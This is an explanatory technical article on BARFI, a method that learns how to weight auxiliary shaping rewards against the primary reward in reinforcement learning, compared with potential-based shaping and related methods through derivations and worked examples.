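# BARFI: learning how to combine auxiliary rewards with the primary reward in reinforcement learning

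## Reward shaping and how it can mislead a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward that defines a task often comes too rarely to learn from, so a designer adds an auxiliary reward to guide the program towards doing the task. The program may then learn to collect the auxiliary reward without doing the task well. BARFI (behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization) learns how much weight to give the auxiliary reward, based on how much of the original reward the resulting behaviour earns. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts introduced it in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* at the NeurIPS conference in 2023.

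### The learning problem

A reinforcement learning task unfolds in steps. At step $t$ the agent, which is the learning program, is in some state $S_t$ (a square on a grid, say, or the angle and speed of a pole) and takes an action $A_t$. The environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent chooses by a policy $\pi_\theta$, which assigns a probability to every action in every state; $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers, often the weights of a neural network, that fix these probabilities. Training aims to make the expected return as large as possible:

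$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r_p(S_t, A_t)\Big].$$

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The primary reward function $r_p$ defines the task, and the designer judges the final policy by it.

REINFORCE, one of the oldest training methods, estimates a policy gradient: from sampled episodes it works out how to change $\theta$ so as to raise the expected return. For a single episode the estimate is

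$$\hat\Delta(\theta, r_p) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} G_t\,\psi_\theta(S_t, A_t), \qquad \psi_\theta(s,a) = \frac{d \ln \pi_\theta(s,a)}{d\theta}.$$

The factor $\psi_\theta(S_t, A_t)$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to make action $A_t$ more likely in state $S_t$. The number $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, $r_p(S_t, A_t) + \gamma\, r_p(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) + \gamma^2\, r_p(S_{t+2}, A_{t+2}) + \cdots$. REINFORCE therefore raises each action's probability in proportion to the reward that followed it.

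The formula also shows why sparse rewards are a problem. Suppose $r_p$ is 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else. If the untrained agent never reaches the goal, every $G_t$ is zero, so the estimate is zero and the policy does not change.

### Adding the hint to the reward

The usual remedy is to add an auxiliary reward $r_{aux}$ for behaviour that the designer believes will lead to success. The simplest method, the naive combination, trains the agent on the sum $r_p + r_{aux}$.

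Gupta and colleagues illustrate the danger on a small grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and reaching the goal in the top right corner gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. The auxiliary reward gives 50 for entering the centre, which is on the way to the goal. An agent that repeatedly steps out of the centre and back in collects 50 every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this gives a discounted total of about 2,500 if the episode lasts long enough. An agent that crosses the centre once and goes on to the goal collects at most 150. REINFORCE, trained on the sum of the two rewards, learned to loop around the centre and failed the task.

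*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) retells a case that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published in 1998. A program learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the same shaping reward on every lap. In the BARFI paper's terms, such an auxiliary reward is misspecified, meaning that a policy that is optimal for $r_p + r_{aux}$ may not be optimal for the primary reward $r_p$ alone.

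### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that closes this loophole. The designer writes down a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how promising the state is, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential at each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi$ is 50 at the centre of the grid and 0 elsewhere, an agent that steps into the centre now receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. Stepping out one step later gives a reward of −50, which is discounted to −49.5, so the total shaping reward for the loop is zero.

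The same cancellation works along any path. When one adds up the shaping rewards of a whole episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(S_{k+1}) - \Phi(S_k)\big) = \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(S_{T+1}) - \Phi(S_0).$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero in the states that end an episode, only $-\Phi(S_0)$ remains. This shifts every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people often read too much into this converse. It shows that no other form is safe in every environment, but a specific added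 reward of another form may still be safe in a given environment.

The theorem leaves the choice of $\Phi$ open. Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function $V^*(s)$, the best return obtainable from $s$, but a designer can compute it only after solving the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of $V^*$ and reports faster training across a suite of 40 Atari games.

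How much can a potential help, given that it leaves the solution alone? For Q-learning the answer is oddly deflating. Q-learning keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, and after each step it corrects the entry by a fraction of an error term. With potential-based shaping the error is

$$r_p + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

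If we write $Q' = Q + \Phi$, this becomes $r_p + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a)$, which is the error of an unshaped learner with the table $Q'$. A shaped learner that starts from zero and an unshaped one that starts from $\Phi(s)$ therefore make the same corrections at every step. Their tables differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions the same way. Wiewiora (2011) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003. The equivalence holds when values are stored in a table and the rule for choosing actions depends only on their ranking. Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks.

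The agent's initial values can still affect learning speed considerably. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a 25-by-25 grid with $V^*$ itself as the potential, so the best action in each state has a shaped value of exactly zero and every other action has a negative one. If the initial values are slightly below zero, the best action stands out as soon as the agent tries it, whereas initial values of zero leave it tied with every untried action even though the potential is perfect.

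### What a potential does to the policy gradient

Gupta and colleagues prove a companion result for REINFORCE, which they call Property 1. Put the shaped reward into the gradient formula. The shaping terms from step $t$ onwards cancel as before and leave $-\Phi(S_t)$, so the expected gradient changes by

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \psi_\theta(S_t, A_t)\,\Phi(S_t)\Big].$$

Within any one state $\Phi(S_t)$ is a constant, and the average of $\psi_\theta$ over the policy's own actions is zero:

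$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(s,a)\,\frac{d \ln \pi_\theta(s,a)}{d\theta} = \frac{d}{d\theta}\sum_a \pi_\theta(s,a) = \frac{d}{d\theta}\,1 = 0.$$

The extra term vanishes. On average, potential-based shaping gives REINFORCE the same update as no shaping.

Shaping does change individual updates, and the second half of Property 1 concerns their variance. In a one-step episode with a single state and a single parameter, shaping changes the variance of the update by $\mathbb{E}[\psi_\theta^2(\Phi^2 - 2\Phi r_p)]$, which is positive whenever $\Phi$ is positive and more than twice the reward of every action. Suppose two equally likely actions give rewards of 1 and 0, with $\psi_\theta$ equal to 0.5 and −0.5. Without shaping, the updates are 0.5 and 0, with mean 0.25 and variance 0.0625. With a potential of 3, the updates are −1 and 1.5, so the mean is still 0.25 but the variance is 25 times as large.

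A potential of 0.5, by contrast, makes both updates exactly 0.25 and removes the variance. The potential acts as a baseline, a quantity subtracted from returns to reduce noise. The paper's appendix writes the variance result as a general inequality, but the proof supports only the weaker statement in the main text, that the variance can rise. According to the paper, using $V^*$ as the potential is likely to cause trouble while the policy is still mediocre, because early in training the potential is far above anything the agent earns.

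### When the hint is about actions

Many useful hints concern what to do, and a function of the state alone cannot express them. For CartPole, the task of keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, Gupta and colleagues tuned a standard controller that solves the problem. Their auxiliary reward pays 5 when the agent's action matches the controller's and −1 when it does not. To compare BARFI with potential-based shaping they put this reward in the place of the potential:

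$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a), \qquad \Phi = r_{aux}.$$

The sum still cancels, but now it leaves $-\Phi(S_t, A_t)$, which varies with the action. In a state $s$ the contribution to the expected gradient is

$$-\sum_a \pi_\theta(s,a)\,\psi_\theta(s,a)\,\Phi(s,a) = -\frac{d}{d\theta}\sum_a \pi_\theta(s,a)\,\Phi(s,a).$$

This no longer averages out, and it moves the policy towards a lower average potential, away from the actions the designer meant to favour. In CartPole, the correct action carries a penalty of 5 and the wrong one a bonus of 1, which puts the correct action at a disadvantage of 6. The correct action can still have the higher total return where a mistake lowers the primary return by more than 6. A single wrong push on a nearly upright pole usually lowers it by less, since the next push can undo the mistake.

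The paper's explanation starts with a single step. If the agent acts correctly twice in a row, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, which may deter good actions. This penalty is small, but the agent receives it at every step, and with a discount of 0.99 the discounted total is 5.

Shaping fails here because of when its rewards arrive. The positive part of an action's shaping reward arrives with the previous step's reward, while the negative part arrives with the action itself. REINFORCE credits an action only with rewards from its own step onwards, because it assumes that an action cannot affect earlier rewards. Here an action can, so REINFORCE credits it with the negative part of the shaping reward but not the positive part. If the hint's signs are reversed so that it rewards the wrong actions, the same mechanism favours the right ones. The CartPole scores follow this reversed pattern.

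### Earlier methods for advice about actions

Gupta and colleagues justify their extension by saying that "there is no prescribed way" to design potential-based shaping from an action-dependent reward. For methods that learn action values, one had existed for twenty years. In 2003 Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended potentials to state-action pairs and gave the correction that goes with them. The shaped values equal the true ones minus $\Phi(s,a)$, so the agent must add the potential back when it chooses:

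$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a \big(Q^*_{shaped}(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big).$$

In CartPole, this adds 5 back to the correct action and subtracts 1 from the wrong one, which restores their true ranking. The BARFI paper cites Wiewiora's note on initialisation but not this work.

The omission matters less for REINFORCE than it might seem. The analogous correction would add $\Phi(S_t,A_t)$ back to the return that follows each action, but this would recover the primary return exactly, so the advice could neither mislead the agent nor help it. The CartPole comparison tests an uncorrected extension that the guarantee does not cover.

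In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method that accepts any reward an expert gives and learns a potential from it during training. The potential is a second table of values, trained on the expert's reward with its sign reversed. Once it settles, the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ reproduces the expert's reward on average. They argued that only the potential's initial value needed correcting for, so no correction would be needed if it started at zero.

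Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan herself, showed that this is wrong, because the term left over at step $t$ is the current potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$, which equals the initial one only at the first step. They tested this on a two-by-two grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never reached the optimal policy, even with extra exploration, but a version that added back $\Phi_t$ did. With a helpful expert, however, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The learned potential keeps falling as positive advice accumulates, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the advised actions.

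Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the task's values and the advice's values separately, lets the advice bias its choice of action, and reduces that bias to zero over training. PIES sped up learning with good advice on a 20-by-20 grid and a cart-pole task, and it recovered from bad advice on the grid. However, on the grid they chose a decay ten times slower for good advice than for bad, and a designer who already knows whether the advice is good has much less need for the method.

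*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a later method, ADOPS, that corrects the reward itself. ADOPS separately estimates the value that comes from the task and from the hint. If an action is worse for the task than the policy's average, ADOPS lowers the hint until the action is also worse with the hint included. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the hint, where necessary, until the action is at least as good with the hint included. Unlike in potential-based methods, the total reward from the hint may depend on the agent's actions. The proof that ADOPS preserves optimality assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that does not settle on a policy when changing one action in one state would plainly improve it.

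ADOPS was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, using a common exploration bonus as the auxiliary reward. An adapted version of PIES did well at first, but its performance collapsed halfway through training as the bonus neared zero. One potential-based conversion never scored. It subtracts the whole bonus at the end of an episode, divided by $\gamma^{N-1}$ for an episode of $N$ steps. With a discount of 0.99 and a thousand steps, this multiplies the subtracted amount by about 23,000. All versions of ADOPS finished above the plain exploration bonus, but only the one that phased in the correction gradually did so by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038, 20 runs). ADOPS appeared two years after BARFI, so the 2023 BARFI paper could not have included it as a comparison.

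### When a hint provably speeds learning

Most of these results concern whether a hint is safe, but a safe hint may be useless. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved that certain hints reduce the amount of experience an agent needs to learn. (This is Abhishek Gupta, not Dhawal Gupta, the first author of the BARFI paper.) Their hint is a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of the optimal value $V^*(s)$, which must satisfy $V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$ in every state for some factor $\beta \ge 1$.

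They build on UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates how the environment behaves from counts of past transitions and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Their version makes two changes. It scales the bonus roughly as $\tilde V/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N$ counts the earlier tries, so the agent spends less effort on unpromising regions. It also caps every estimated value at $\beta\tilde V(s)$, which exposes poor actions sooner. The theorem bounds the regret, the total return lost over $T$ episodes by comparison with an optimal policy. In its informal version the bound has the form

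$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\big(B \log(T/\delta) + \text{Regret}_{UCBVI}(S_{remain}, A, T)\big),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $B$ depends on the task and the quality of the hint, and $S_{remain}$ is the set of states that the hint could not rule out. The first term grows only logarithmically with $T$, the second as $\sqrt{T}$, so in the long run the agent pays for exploring the remaining states only. In the authors' example an agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a good hint lets it ignore the half without the goal.

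This does not contradict Wiewiora's equivalence or Property 1, because the hint enters through the exploration bonus and the cap on values, and the learner, unlike Q-learning and REINFORCE, builds a model of its environment. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) draws the same contrast. The algorithm can find a suitable $\beta$ during training, but only if one exists. None exists for the grid bonus of 50 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, read as an estimate of value. The bonus is zero in squares from which the agent can reach the goal, so multiplying it by any finite $\beta$ still gives zero, which is not an upper bound on the positive values of those squares.

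## The two-level objective and the reward it learns

Potential-based shaping protects the task by restricting the form of the hint. BARFI accepts a hint of any form and learns how far to use it. It trains the policy on a behavior alignment reward $r_\phi$, which blends the primary and auxiliary rewards according to adjustable numbers $\phi$. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues used the blend

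$$r_\phi = \phi_1 + \phi_2\,r_p + \phi_3\,r_{aux}.$$

The weights $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ scale the primary and auxiliary rewards, respectively, and may vary from state to state. The term $\phi_1$ is an extra reward that BARFI learns from scratch. If $\phi_1$ is 0 and both weights are 1, $r_\phi$ is the naive combination. If $\phi_3$ is 0 instead, only the primary reward remains.

Since $\phi_3$ depends only on the state, it scales the auxiliary reward by the same factor for every action in that state. It cannot keep a good auxiliary reward for one action and drop a bad one for another. The term $\phi_1$ also depends on the action, so it can correct the reward for individual actions.

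### Training on one reward and judging by another

BARFI looks for the blend that solves a two-level problem:

$$\phi^*, \varphi^* \in \arg\max_{\phi,\,\varphi}\; J(\theta(\phi,\varphi)) - \lambda_\gamma\,\gamma_\varphi, \qquad \text{where } \theta(\phi,\varphi) = \text{Alg}(r_\phi, \gamma_\varphi).$$

The inner loop runs Alg, which stands for any algorithm that trains a policy, such as REINFORCE. Alg takes the reward $r_\phi$ and a learned discount $\gamma_\varphi$, which has its own parameter $\varphi$, and returns the policy to which training converges. The paper assumes that it does converge. The outer loop measures $J$, this policy's expected return on the primary reward under the task's own discount $\gamma$, and then passes new values of $\phi$ and $\varphi$ to the inner loop.

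The auxiliary reward does not appear in $J$, so a policy gains nothing in the outer loop by collecting it. In the grid example, an agent that loops around the centre forever has a $J$ of zero. Suppose $\phi_1$ is 0 and $\phi_2$ is 1. If $\phi_3$, the weight on the auxiliary reward, is 1, looping has the highest return in the inner loop, as it did under the naive combination. If $\phi_3$ is 0.02, looping returns only about 50 and reaching the goal returns up to 101, so the best policy finishes the task and still gets a small bonus for passing through the centre. A weight of 0 removes the auxiliary reward, and a negative weight, which BARFI learned in the grid experiment, penalises visiting the centre. A negative weight can even make a misleading auxiliary reward useful, because a reward that favours the wrong one of two actions then favours the right one.

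The objective also limits how much harm a hint can do. One choice is to train on $r_p$ alone with the ordinary discount $\gamma$. If this gives a return of $J_0$, it scores $J_0 - \lambda_\gamma\gamma$ in the outer objective, and the best choice must score at least as much. The best choice's return on the primary reward is therefore at least $J_0 - \lambda_\gamma\gamma$, however bad the hint. This bound holds for the true optimum, which a search that changes $\phi$ in small steps may not reach.

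### The penalty on the learned discount

If Alg can already find a good policy from $r_p$ alone, then a blend that ignores the auxiliary reward is among those that maximise $J$. $J$ alone does not favour blends that speed up learning. The term $\lambda_\gamma\gamma_\varphi$ favours such blends by penalising a high learned discount.

Penalizing sparse rewards would not ensure useful feedback, because a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense but carries no information about how to reach the goal. In episodes that run out of time before the agent reaches the goal, the rewards after a given step add up to the same total whatever action the agent takes at that step, so REINFORCE cannot tell good actions from bad ones. Gupta and colleagues want feedback that is "instructive", meaning that it agrees with the designer's goals, and "instantaneous", meaning that the reward at each step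 already indicates the best action.

A low discount favours rewards that give prompt, correct feedback. With a discount of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value. With a discount of 0.5 it keeps about one millionth, so an agent trained only on a distant goal reward would learn almost nothing. A blend that still produces a good policy at 0.5 must reward the right actions within a step or two. The feedback must also be correct, because the outer loop scores the policy by its full return on $r_p$. At a discount of zero the inner loop maximises only the immediate reward, so $r_\phi$ must rank the actions in each state by itself, which it would do perfectly if it equalled the optimal action values.

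The designer has to choose $\lambda_\gamma$, which sets how much primary return the outer loop may give up for faster feedback. The learned discount lies between 0 and 1, so with a $\lambda_\gamma$ of 10 the outer loop could give up as much as 10 units of return. That is a small loss in a task with a return of 500, but more than the entire return in a task where it is 1.

### Correcting the learning algorithm through the reward

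A learned reward can also compensate for flaws in the algorithm that trains on it. REINFORCE, in its usual form, has such a flaw. The objective $J$ discounts everything that happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so its true gradient is

$$\Delta_\gamma(\theta, r_p) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\,\psi_\theta(S_t,A_t)\,G_t\Big].$$

Most implementations leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ because the update then tends to need less data. Chris Nota and Philip Thomas showed that this update is not the gradient of any function and that following it can lead to a worse policy.

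Property 2 in the BARFI paper states that some $r_\phi$ and $\gamma_\varphi$ make the flawed update equal to the true gradient. The proof constructs them. Let $q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected primary return after action $a$ in state $s$ under the current policy. Let $\bar d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes $a$ in $s$, and let $d_\gamma(s,a)$ be the same count with a visit at step $t$ counting only $\gamma^t$. If we group the terms of the true gradient by state and action, we get

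$$\Delta_\gamma(\theta, r_p) = \sum_{s,a} d_\gamma(s,a)\,\psi_\theta(s,a)\,q^\pi(s,a).$$

Now set the learned discount to zero. Only the immediate reward is left in the inner loop's update, which becomes

$$\Delta_{on} = \sum_{s,a} \bar d(s,a)\,\psi_\theta(s,a)\,r_\phi(s,a).$$

The two are equal if

$$r_\phi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a)\,\frac{d_\gamma(s,a)}{\bar d(s,a)}.$$

The policy's probability of choosing an action cancels, so the ratio is the same for every action in a state and does not change how those actions are ranked. The ratio reduces the influence of states that the agent reaches late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 0.37 for a state that the agent can reach only at step 100.

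Property 3 concerns off-policy learning, in which an agent improves its policy $\pi$ with data that an older policy $\beta$ collected. A full correction multiplies each reward by a product of ratios, one for every action up to that point. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5 at every step, the product after 50 steps is about 9,100. Because the products can grow this large, many algorithms drop most of the ratios and accept some bias. According to Property 3, an update with no ratios can match the fully corrected one. The construction again sets the discount to zero, and the reward is $q^\pi(s,a)\,d_\gamma^\pi(s,a)/\bar d^\beta(s,a)$, where the denominator measures the older policy's visits. The older policy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

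Both results show that a suitable reward exists, but not that BARFI finds it. The action values and visit frequencies in the formulas belong to the current policy and change with it, whereas the inner loop keeps $r_\phi$ constant while it trains. A reward built from the best policy would at least leave that policy in place, since the true gradient is zero there, but building it requires that policy's action values, and estimating action values is much of the work of reinforcement learning. The formula for $r_\phi$ must also be flexible enough to express the required reward. If both given rewards are zero in a state, only $\phi_1$ can supply it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such questions apply to their examples, which they offer to illustrate what an optimised reward could do.

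### Earlier methods that learn a reward

BARFI builds on an older idea, that the best reward for training an agent may differ from the measure of its success. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formally defined the optimal reward as the one, from a set of candidate reward functions, that leads to the highest expected fitness for a given agent over a distribution of environments. Fitness is a score given to the agent's whole history.

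They tested the idea on a simulated animal in a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the animal was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, so it rewarded relief from thirst even though the fitness function did not. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked when thirst added a penalty of 0.04. The animal learned by Q-learning, which eventually finds the best policy for its reward, but it lived for only 75,000 steps. Rewarding relief from thirst helped it learn within that time.

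Trying every candidate reward is impractical for larger sets. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, 2010) instead used gradient ascent to adjust the reward's parameters during the agent's lifetime, and proved that the method converges. Their agents planned by looking ahead in a model of the environment, and the method changed only the reward that the planner used.

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the approach to agents that learn their policies. Their method trains the policy on the task's reward plus a learned "intrinsic" reward multiplied by a constant. After each policy update, it estimates how a change in the intrinsic reward would have altered that update, and whether the altered policy would have earned more of the task's reward. It then adjusts the intrinsic reward accordingly. The method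 raised scores on most of 15 Atari games. The comparison favoured it somewhat, since its reported scores were the best from a search over 24 settings, while the baseline used its standard settings. The method learns the whole intrinsic reward from scratch, much as BARFI learns $\phi_1$, so it has no designer's hint to weigh.

The closest predecessor does start from a hint. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, introduced BiPaRS (bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping), which trains the policy on a weighted hint and chooses the weights to maximise the true reward. With the same symbols for both methods, the two formulas are:

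$$\text{BiPaRS:}\quad r_p + z_\phi\,r_{aux}$$

$$\text{BARFI:}\quad \phi_1 + \phi_2\,r_p + \phi_3\,r_{aux}$$

BiPaRS already used two-level weighting of a hint before 2023. Like BARFI, it can shrink, cancel or reverse a hint, and Hu and colleagues reported experiments in which it ignored harmful shaping rewards or turned them into helpful ones. BARFI adds a weight on the primary reward, the free term $\phi_1$, and the learned discount with its penalty. It also computes the outer loop's gradient differently, using the condition that the inner loop has converged.

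Compared with BiPaRS, the free term $\phi_1$ adds flexibility only where the hint is zero. The BiPaRS weight varies by state and action, so it can turn any nonzero hint into any number. In CartPole, where the hint is always 5 or −1, BiPaRS could in principle express every reward that BARFI can. In the grid, the hint is zero except on entering the centre, so everywhere else $\phi_1$ can add reward and BiPaRS cannot. The BARFI paper does not discuss this overlap. It mentions BiPaRS briefly among related methods, and in one place groups it with those that learn the parameters of potential functions, although BiPaRS accepts any shaping reward.

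### No proof that the optimal policy survives

Bahrpeyma's review of August 2026 sorts methods that change the reward during training by the strongest guarantee that holds for each. BARFI, BiPaRS and the method of Zheng and colleagues are in the fourth of five classes. These methods use measured performance to choose the reward, but no proof shows that they preserve or eventually recover the optimal policies. The method of Sorg and colleagues is one class higher because it has a convergence proof for its own objective.

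The review covers six methods that add a shaping reward and adjust it by measured performance, and it credits none of them with preserving the optimal policy exactly. Five are in the fourth class. The sixth is ROSA, which Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023) designed in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* as a game in which one agent constructs shaping rewards for another. They claim that ROSA preserves the optimal policy, but Bahrpeyma credits them only with a proof of convergence under certain assumptions. Bahrpeyma also stresses that this is an observation about the methods reviewed, and that nothing proves performance-based adjustment incompatible with exact preservation. One could, for instance, learn a potential instead of a reward, so that the form of the shaping term itself preserves the optimal policy.

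BARFI lacks the proof partly because of its aim. Potential-based shaping keeps the same policies optimal whether or not the agent finds one of them. BARFI may choose an $r_\phi$ with different optimal policies if the policy that training produces earns more primary reward, just as the thirst penalty helped the simulated animal. Its safety therefore depends on how well the outer loop searches and how accurately it measures $J$.

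### The primary reward has to be right

The outer loop evaluates policies only by $r_p$, so BARFI passes any mistake in $r_p$ on to the policy. Suppose the designer of the grid had put the reward of 50 for entering the centre into the primary reward. Looping would then have the highest $J$, and the outer loop would favour blends that produce it. An auxiliary reward that steered the agent towards the goal would tend to lower $J$, so BARFI could learn to suppress it.

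The designer must therefore decide which rewards are part of the task and which are only there to help learning. One of the paper's tests uses a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The primary reward is forward movement, and the auxiliary reward is a penalty for the force applied at the joints. The outer loop can drop the penalty if the robot runs further without it. That is fine if the penalty is only meant to help learning, but a designer who wants to protect the motors must include the penalty in the primary reward, $r_p$.

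Even a correct primary reward can be too rare to guide the outer loop. If no policy the agent tries reaches the goal, the measured $J$ is zero for every blend, whether the hint is good or bad.

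## How BARFI computes its updates

The outer loop updates $\phi$ based on how a small change in the reward would alter the primary return of the trained policy. BARFI computes this effect from a single trained policy, using an implicit gradient. This avoids retraining the policy once for every adjustable number in $\phi$, which would take a hundred extra training runs per update for a reward function with a hundred such numbers.

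### Differentiating the end of training

The chain rule splits the derivative into two factors:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = \underbrace{\frac{dJ}{d\theta}}_{v}\;\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}.$$

The first factor, $v$, is the policy gradient for the primary reward, which REINFORCE can estimate from episodes. The second is the shift in the trained policy's parameters when the reward changes. It is harder to obtain, because $\theta$ comes out of a long series of updates. Gupta and colleagues avoid following that series by using a property of its endpoint. Write $\Delta(\theta, \phi)$ for the inner loop's update. Once training has converged, the update is zero:

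$$\Delta(\theta(\phi), \phi) = 0.$$

If the reward changes slightly and training converges again, the update is zero at the new policy too. The left side therefore stays at zero as $\phi$ varies, and so its total derivative is zero:

$$A + H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = 0, \qquad A = \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \phi}, \quad H = \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}.$$

Solving for $d\theta/d\phi$ and substituting it into the chain rule gives the implicit gradient:

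$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi} = -\,v\,H^{-1}A.$$

$A$ measures how much a change in the reward changes the inner update for a policy that had converged. $H$, the Hessian or matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective, measures how quickly the inner update changes to counteract this as the policy moves. Together they give how far the policy moves before it converges again, and $v$ converts that movement into a change in primary return. The gradient for the learned discount has the same form, with the derivative of $\Delta$ with respect to $\varphi$ replacing $A$, and an extra term for the penalty on a high discount.

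### An example with two actions

Suppose an episode consists of one choice between two actions, and the policy takes the first with probability $P(a_1) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The primary reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so $J = P(a_1)$. The auxiliary reward is misleading: it gives 0 for the first action and 2 for the second. BARFI has only one number to learn, the weight $w$ on the auxiliary reward. The inner loop maximises the expected blended reward minus a penalty of $0.125\,\theta^2$, so with $p = P(a_1)$ its update is

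$$\Delta = p(1-p)(1-2w) - 0.25\,\theta.$$

Setting this to zero gives the trained policy for each $w$. Differentiation gives the other quantities, $v = p(1-p)$, $A = -2p(1-p)$ and $H = p(1-p)(1-2p)(1-2w) - 0.25$.

| $w$ | $\theta$ | $P(a_1)$ | $H$ | $A$ | $dJ/dw$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.842 | 0.301 | −0.334 | −0.421 | −0.265 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.250 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.699 | −0.334 | −0.421 | −0.265 |
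| −1 | 1.637 | 0.837 | −0.526 | −0.273 | −0.071 |

At $w = 1$, the naive combination, the policy usually takes the wrong action. The gradient is negative, so the outer loop lowers $w$. Based on the gradient, lowering $w$ to 0.9 should raise $P(a_1)$ by about 0.027, and retraining at 0.9 raises it by 0.029.

At $w = 0$ the hint has no effect on the policy, but the gradient is still negative because the penalty on $\theta$ holds $P(a_1)$ down to 0.699. A negative $w$ counteracts the penalty by punishing the second action.

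### Why the policy needs a penalty

Without the penalty on $\theta$, the outer loop would have no useful gradient in the same example. Training would drive $P(a_1)$ towards 0 for any $w$ above 0.5, where the second action has the higher blended reward, and towards 1 for any $w$ below 0.5. $J$ would then be flat on both sides of 0.5, with a jump between them. The formula would also fail, because it divides by $H$, which approaches zero as the policy becomes certain.

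A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ makes the trained policy change gradually with the reward. It also subtracts $\lambda$ from every eigenvalue of $H$ (the factors by which $H$ stretches space along particular directions), which keeps the eigenvalues for flat directions away from zero. Gupta and colleagues also describe an alternative, entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for staying random. Their best settings used a $\lambda$ of 0.25 in the grid and 1 in CartPole, but 0 in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. A short inner loop also keeps $\theta$ from growing without bound, which may be why MountainCar did not need the penalty.

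### Avoiding the matrix

A policy with 10,000 parameters has an $H$ with 100 million entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of $10^{12}$ operations. BARFI never builds $H$. It replaces the inverse with a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series $1/\alpha = 1 + (1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)^2 + \cdots$. For a matrix $M$ with positive eigenvalues,

$$M^{-1} = \eta \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (I - \eta M)^i,$$

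provided that the scale $\eta$ is small enough, for instance one divided by the largest eigenvalue. BARFI stops at a chosen order $n$.

Each further term requires only multiplying a vector $u$ by $H$. Automatic differentiation software can compute this product as the derivative of the single number $u \cdot \Delta$ with respect to $\theta$, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The final multiplication by $A$ works the same way, with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$. For a fixed order, time and memory therefore grow linearly with the number of parameters in the policy and the reward function.

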